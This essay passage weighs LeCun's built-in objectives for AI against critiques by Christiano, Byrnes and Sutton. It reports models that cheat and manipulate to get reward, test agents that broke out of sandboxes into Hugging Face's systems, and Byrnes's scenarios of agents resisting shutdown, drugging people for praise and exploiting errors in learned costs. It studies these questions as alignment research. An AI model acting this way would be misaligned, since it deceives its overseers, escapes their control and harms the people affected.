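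Fine-tuning has also reintroduced objectives, in the form of rewards. A model may acquire an aim from these rewards, as the versions of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader suggest, though the rewards aren't intrinsic objectives in LeCun's sense.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that current training gives models a drive to get high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to do so (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, developers who avoided built-in drives have created one unintentionally. A supporter of LeCun could reply that a carefully designed objective would be better than an accidental one. A critic could say that training on rewards causes the problem,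 which is a reason to rely on rewards less.

LeCun himself is unworried. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun considers such incidents preventable and thinks the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents.

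Better sandboxes could well have prevented this break-in. But by LeCun's account, the agents followed their instructions in a way that nobody wanted, which is what people fear from powerful agents with objectives. The robustness he values in objectives also makes containment harder, because an agent that can get around obstacles may also get around safeguards.

### Behaviour that was already in the text

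In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes makes an objection that applies to both arguments. He argues that pretraining on text turns observations into behaviour. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. Brains don't learn this way, because predicting a sight or sound is a different process from sending a command to a muscle.

Suppose you see a man join a queue and come away with ice cream. You learn what happens to people who join the queue, but you will join it yourself only if you want ice cream. According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, but be put off if they despise the skateboarder. A base model, by contrast, continues a text as its writer would without needing any wish to be like the writer.

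If this is right, the success of language models isn't an example of an objective leaving a system free to discover good behaviour, because the training data consisted largely of human behaviour even though the loss didn't specify any. The good conduct of chatbots doesn't show that drives are unnecessary either. The pretrained model could already write like a decent, cooperative person, and fine-tuning on demonstrations and ratings only had to make this more likely. An agent that learns purely from its own actions and rewards would have no such behaviour for training to select. Byrnes expects future AI to be of this kind, and thinks that by default it would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

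His argument also implies that ratings have limits. Suppose 60% of a base model's replies come from patterns of behaviour that are nice and stay nice, 5% from patterns that are nice until there is a chance to exploit someone, and 35% from rude or incoherent patterns. Raters can remove the last group but can't tell the other two apart. Those two then make up 92% and 8% of replies, the same 12 to 1 ratio as before the ratings. The ratio is favourable because most nice behaviour in human writing is sincere. Byrnes suspects that rewards for completing tasks by any means make the ratio worse.

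Text models learn "without behavioural specification" in the sense that developers didn't choose the behaviour. But the training text contains a vast number of demonstrations, which specify fairly precisely how people write in different situations. They don't specify which of these people the model should resemble, which is determined later by prompts and fine-tuning. The phrase fits models of proteins, DNA and random Othello games much better. These models also formed concepts, so a system can acquire concepts without human behaviour to imitate. Byrnes's objection is therefore much stronger as an account of why chatbots behave well than of how models acquire concepts.

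### Is predicting the next word a goal?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also doubts that language models are a good guide to intelligent agents. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He is right that a loss isn't in itself a goal.

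Sutton then argued that without a goal there is no ground truth. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward. In modelling the world, a system's prediction can be checked against what happens. A language model's statements aren't checked in either way, so in his view it has no real knowledge and has learned what a person would say rather than what will happen. He added that an unexpected reply doesn't really surprise the model, because its weights don't change.

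Patel disagreed, arguing that a language model can predict what a user is likely to say next if you ask it to. While solving a maths problem, it can also switch approaches when one is failing. A model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have had the goal of solving the problems. Patel also argued that imitation enables a model to get the right answer sometimes, so that it can then learn from experience.

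They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered copying a small addition to trial and error and learning to predict, which people share with other animals. He pointed out that squirrels learn about their world without going to school. In a later essay, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous and complementary.

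Sutton's claim about ground truth is too strong for pretraining, where each prediction has a correct answer. That answer is often one person's reply to another or the output of a computer program, so a model can learn how people and programs respond. Some language models have learned to simulate text environments well enough to help agents act in them. Sutton's point about fixed weights is better, but it concerns what companies do with a model after training. A model trained by prediction could in principle keep learning.

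Sutton's position in 2026 is closer to Patel's. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he calls language models an amazing breakthrough that amounts to perhaps a quarter of intelligence. His co-founder Javed says any amount of pretraining is fine, and that they object only to stopping learning afterwards.

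MuZero learned a model of its world and planned with it in games, and V-JEPA 2 did the same with a robot arm, so Sutton's further claim that no system has yet done this isn't right as it stands. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He says that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, because existing models mostly predict the next moment, while people plan in larger units such as a flight to another city.

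Sutton's view supports giving an agent some kind of reward, but not any particular set of drives. When Patel asked what the reward should be, Sutton called it arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for an animal it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain, perhaps with an added reward for understanding its environment. These examples are close to LeCun's list, but they don't show which rewards would make an agent safe.

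### Proofs and the physical world

The mathematical results of 2026 challenge the view that language models are the wrong starting point. In October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 attempted, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

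In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which other mathematicians have since verified with several programs (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. OpenAI's model needed much less help and worked mostly from a single prompt (Zvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

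Sutton told Patel that researchers who start from human knowledge always end up locked into it, and lose to those who rely on experience and computing power. That hasn't happened in mathematics so far. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers as recently as 2023, and that their successors have now solved problems no one had been able to solve.

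However, Sutton had set mathematics apart in the same interview, a year before these proofs. In mathematics, he said, a system works out the consequences of known assumptions, and it can have the goal of finding a proof. In the empirical world, it first has to learn what its actions lead to. He repeated the distinction in 2026, pointing out that the proof checker Lean determines exactly what each step of a proof leads to. The proofs don't contradict this distinction, but they limit his case against language models as a foundation for intelligence to areas where nobody knows the rules.

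LeCun responded to the Riemann proof in a similar way. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him asking how there can be superintelligence without fully self-driving cars, when a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. Others replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry passengers.

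The proofs also weaken Byrnes's claim that a language model's competence is 99% imitation. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the model can't have produced them just because a person would have. Byrnes allowed that his estimate might stop being true if training on checkable rewards grew enough, and he wrote that people should then worry more about models scheming against them.

The proofs show how much a system can achieve when it is steered toward a goal that a program can check. Lean rejects false proofs, so a system can't easily earn a reward for passing Lean without a valid proof. No program can check in the same way whether an action harms someone.

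### Objectives that refer to learned concepts

OpenAI's mathematical prompt suggests a view between the two sides. According to Zvi, it told the model that even if a problem was "open", it should resolve it and present a full solution. This sentence could specify the goal because the model already had the concepts it refers to. Perhaps a built-in objective could do the same. Ordinary code can read a battery's voltage, but it can't easily detect harm or consent. A system that has learned a concept of harm through prediction could have a cost such as

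$$C_{\text{harm}}(s) = g(h(s))$$

where *h*(*s*) is the system's learned representation of a situation, and *g* is a small classifier trained on situations that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. If the concept is already there in a readable form, *g* might need few labels.

Parts of this already exist. V-JEPA 2's robot measured its distance from a goal in a learned representation, and the Thought Assessors in Byrnes's theory of the brain would attach innate reactions to learned concepts. LeCun's design seems to need something similar, because he wants the intrinsic cost to respond to other people's joy and pain, which no sensor measures directly.

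The best argument that the two-stage pattern supports built-in objectives is probably that the designer can specify less if prediction supplies the concepts. This makes it more plausible that objectives are simple to engineer. But learned concepts also shorten demonstrations and written rules, so they don't favour objectives over the alternatives.

They also make it harder to keep the cost fixed, as LeCun wants. The agent's representation *h* changes as it learns. If the classifier *g* stays the same, activations that used to indicate pain might later indicate something else. Retraining *g* would solve this, but the cost would no longer be fixed. Freezing both *g* and *h* would keep the cost fixed, but the agent's objective couldn't incorporate anything it later learned about harm.

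### A planner that looks for mistakes

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes criticises the intrinsic cost. He begins with three of the drives LeCun suggests, each of which a robot could satisfy more easily by gaining power over its situation. A robot that dislikes hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to recharge it. One that dislikes pain has a reason to stop people from being able to hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to escape from anyone who might keep it somewhere dull.

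Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks an agent may not learn well without curiosity. Many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive, because an agent is more likely to achieve them if nobody can switch it off. He also doesn't think treating the robots well would be enough. People can be kind to a sociopath without getting sincere kindness in return, and a robot would need some motive for kindness in addition to hunger, pain and curiosity.

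LeCun does propose social drives, but only in a few phrases. Byrnes therefore works out how someone might build them:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves around.
2. Have people rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are happy, whether it has company, whether someone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the robot.
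4. Train a network to predict this score from video.
5. Freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

A robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised it constantly. Byrnes doesn't claim it would necessarily do this, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't do something similar.

The network would also make ordinary mistakes on scenes unlike those in its training data, and planning makes such mistakes much more dangerous. If the learned cost is the true cost plus an error, the plan with the lowest learned cost may be good, or it may only have a large error in its favour. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful but wrongly gets a perfect score. Among ten plans chosen at random, the chance of including such a plan is about 1%. Among 8,000 random plans, the number V-JEPA 2's planner evaluates before each movement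 of its robot arm, the chance is 99.97%, and the planner would rank the harmful plan above any good plan with a less than perfect score.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger its social score. It starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score enormously. This seems harmless until someone wants to turn the film off. The critic has a similar weakness, because it must estimate the future cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. A better planner can invent stranger plans, so it can find more of the critic's errors.

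Experience can correct some of these errors. If a robot misjudges a shelf and a plate falls, the intrinsic cost rises and the critic learns to predict that cost in similar situations. Byrnes accepts that continual learning makes most such mistakes less important. Continual learning doesn't help if the agent takes an irreversible step, such as changing its own reward function, or deliberately avoids experiences that would change its goals. It also doesn't correct errors in the social score itself, because the critic learns from that score.

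Another reply is that fine-tuning has produced useful language-model assistants even though their reward models also have errors. Byrnes discusses this in an imagined conversation with someone who works on language models, and attributes the success to mild optimisation. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, so it has little opportunity to find strange outputs that get high scores. This works because pretraining has already made the model competent. An agent that gets its competence from reward would need much stronger optimisation to do anything useful.

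The imagined opponent answers that even strong optimisation tends to be harmless. A language model that exploits its reward model may just repeat the word "bean", which makes it less capable and no more dangerous. Byrnes replies that this happens because today's reinforcement learning is limited, and that a more powerful method with the same flawed reward would produce a competent agent with strange goals. Reward hacking on coding tasks partly supports this, because the models stay capable while they cheat. But those models are also pretrained on text, so they aren't the kind of agent he has in mind.

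This dispute affects how much learned concepts can help. A classifier for harm might be good enough to choose between a few ordinary plans, or to nudge a model that already behaves fairly well, but could be unsafe as the main target of a powerful planner. A designer can reduce the danger by making the agent consider fewer plans or stay close to human behaviour, but the agent then loses some of the inventiveness that made objectives attractive.

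Byrnes accepts that LeCun's paper is a broad vision that leaves most details for later, but he thinks this detail can't wait. He compares the project to creating a new intelligent species without knowing how to make it care about people. He sees some hope, since designers could choose an AI's drives directly, whereas ours evolved without a plan. He expects a good reward function to look more like readable code than a trained classifier, and guesses that the human genome builds in compassion with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Most people care about others, so some mechanism of this kind must be possible, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it.
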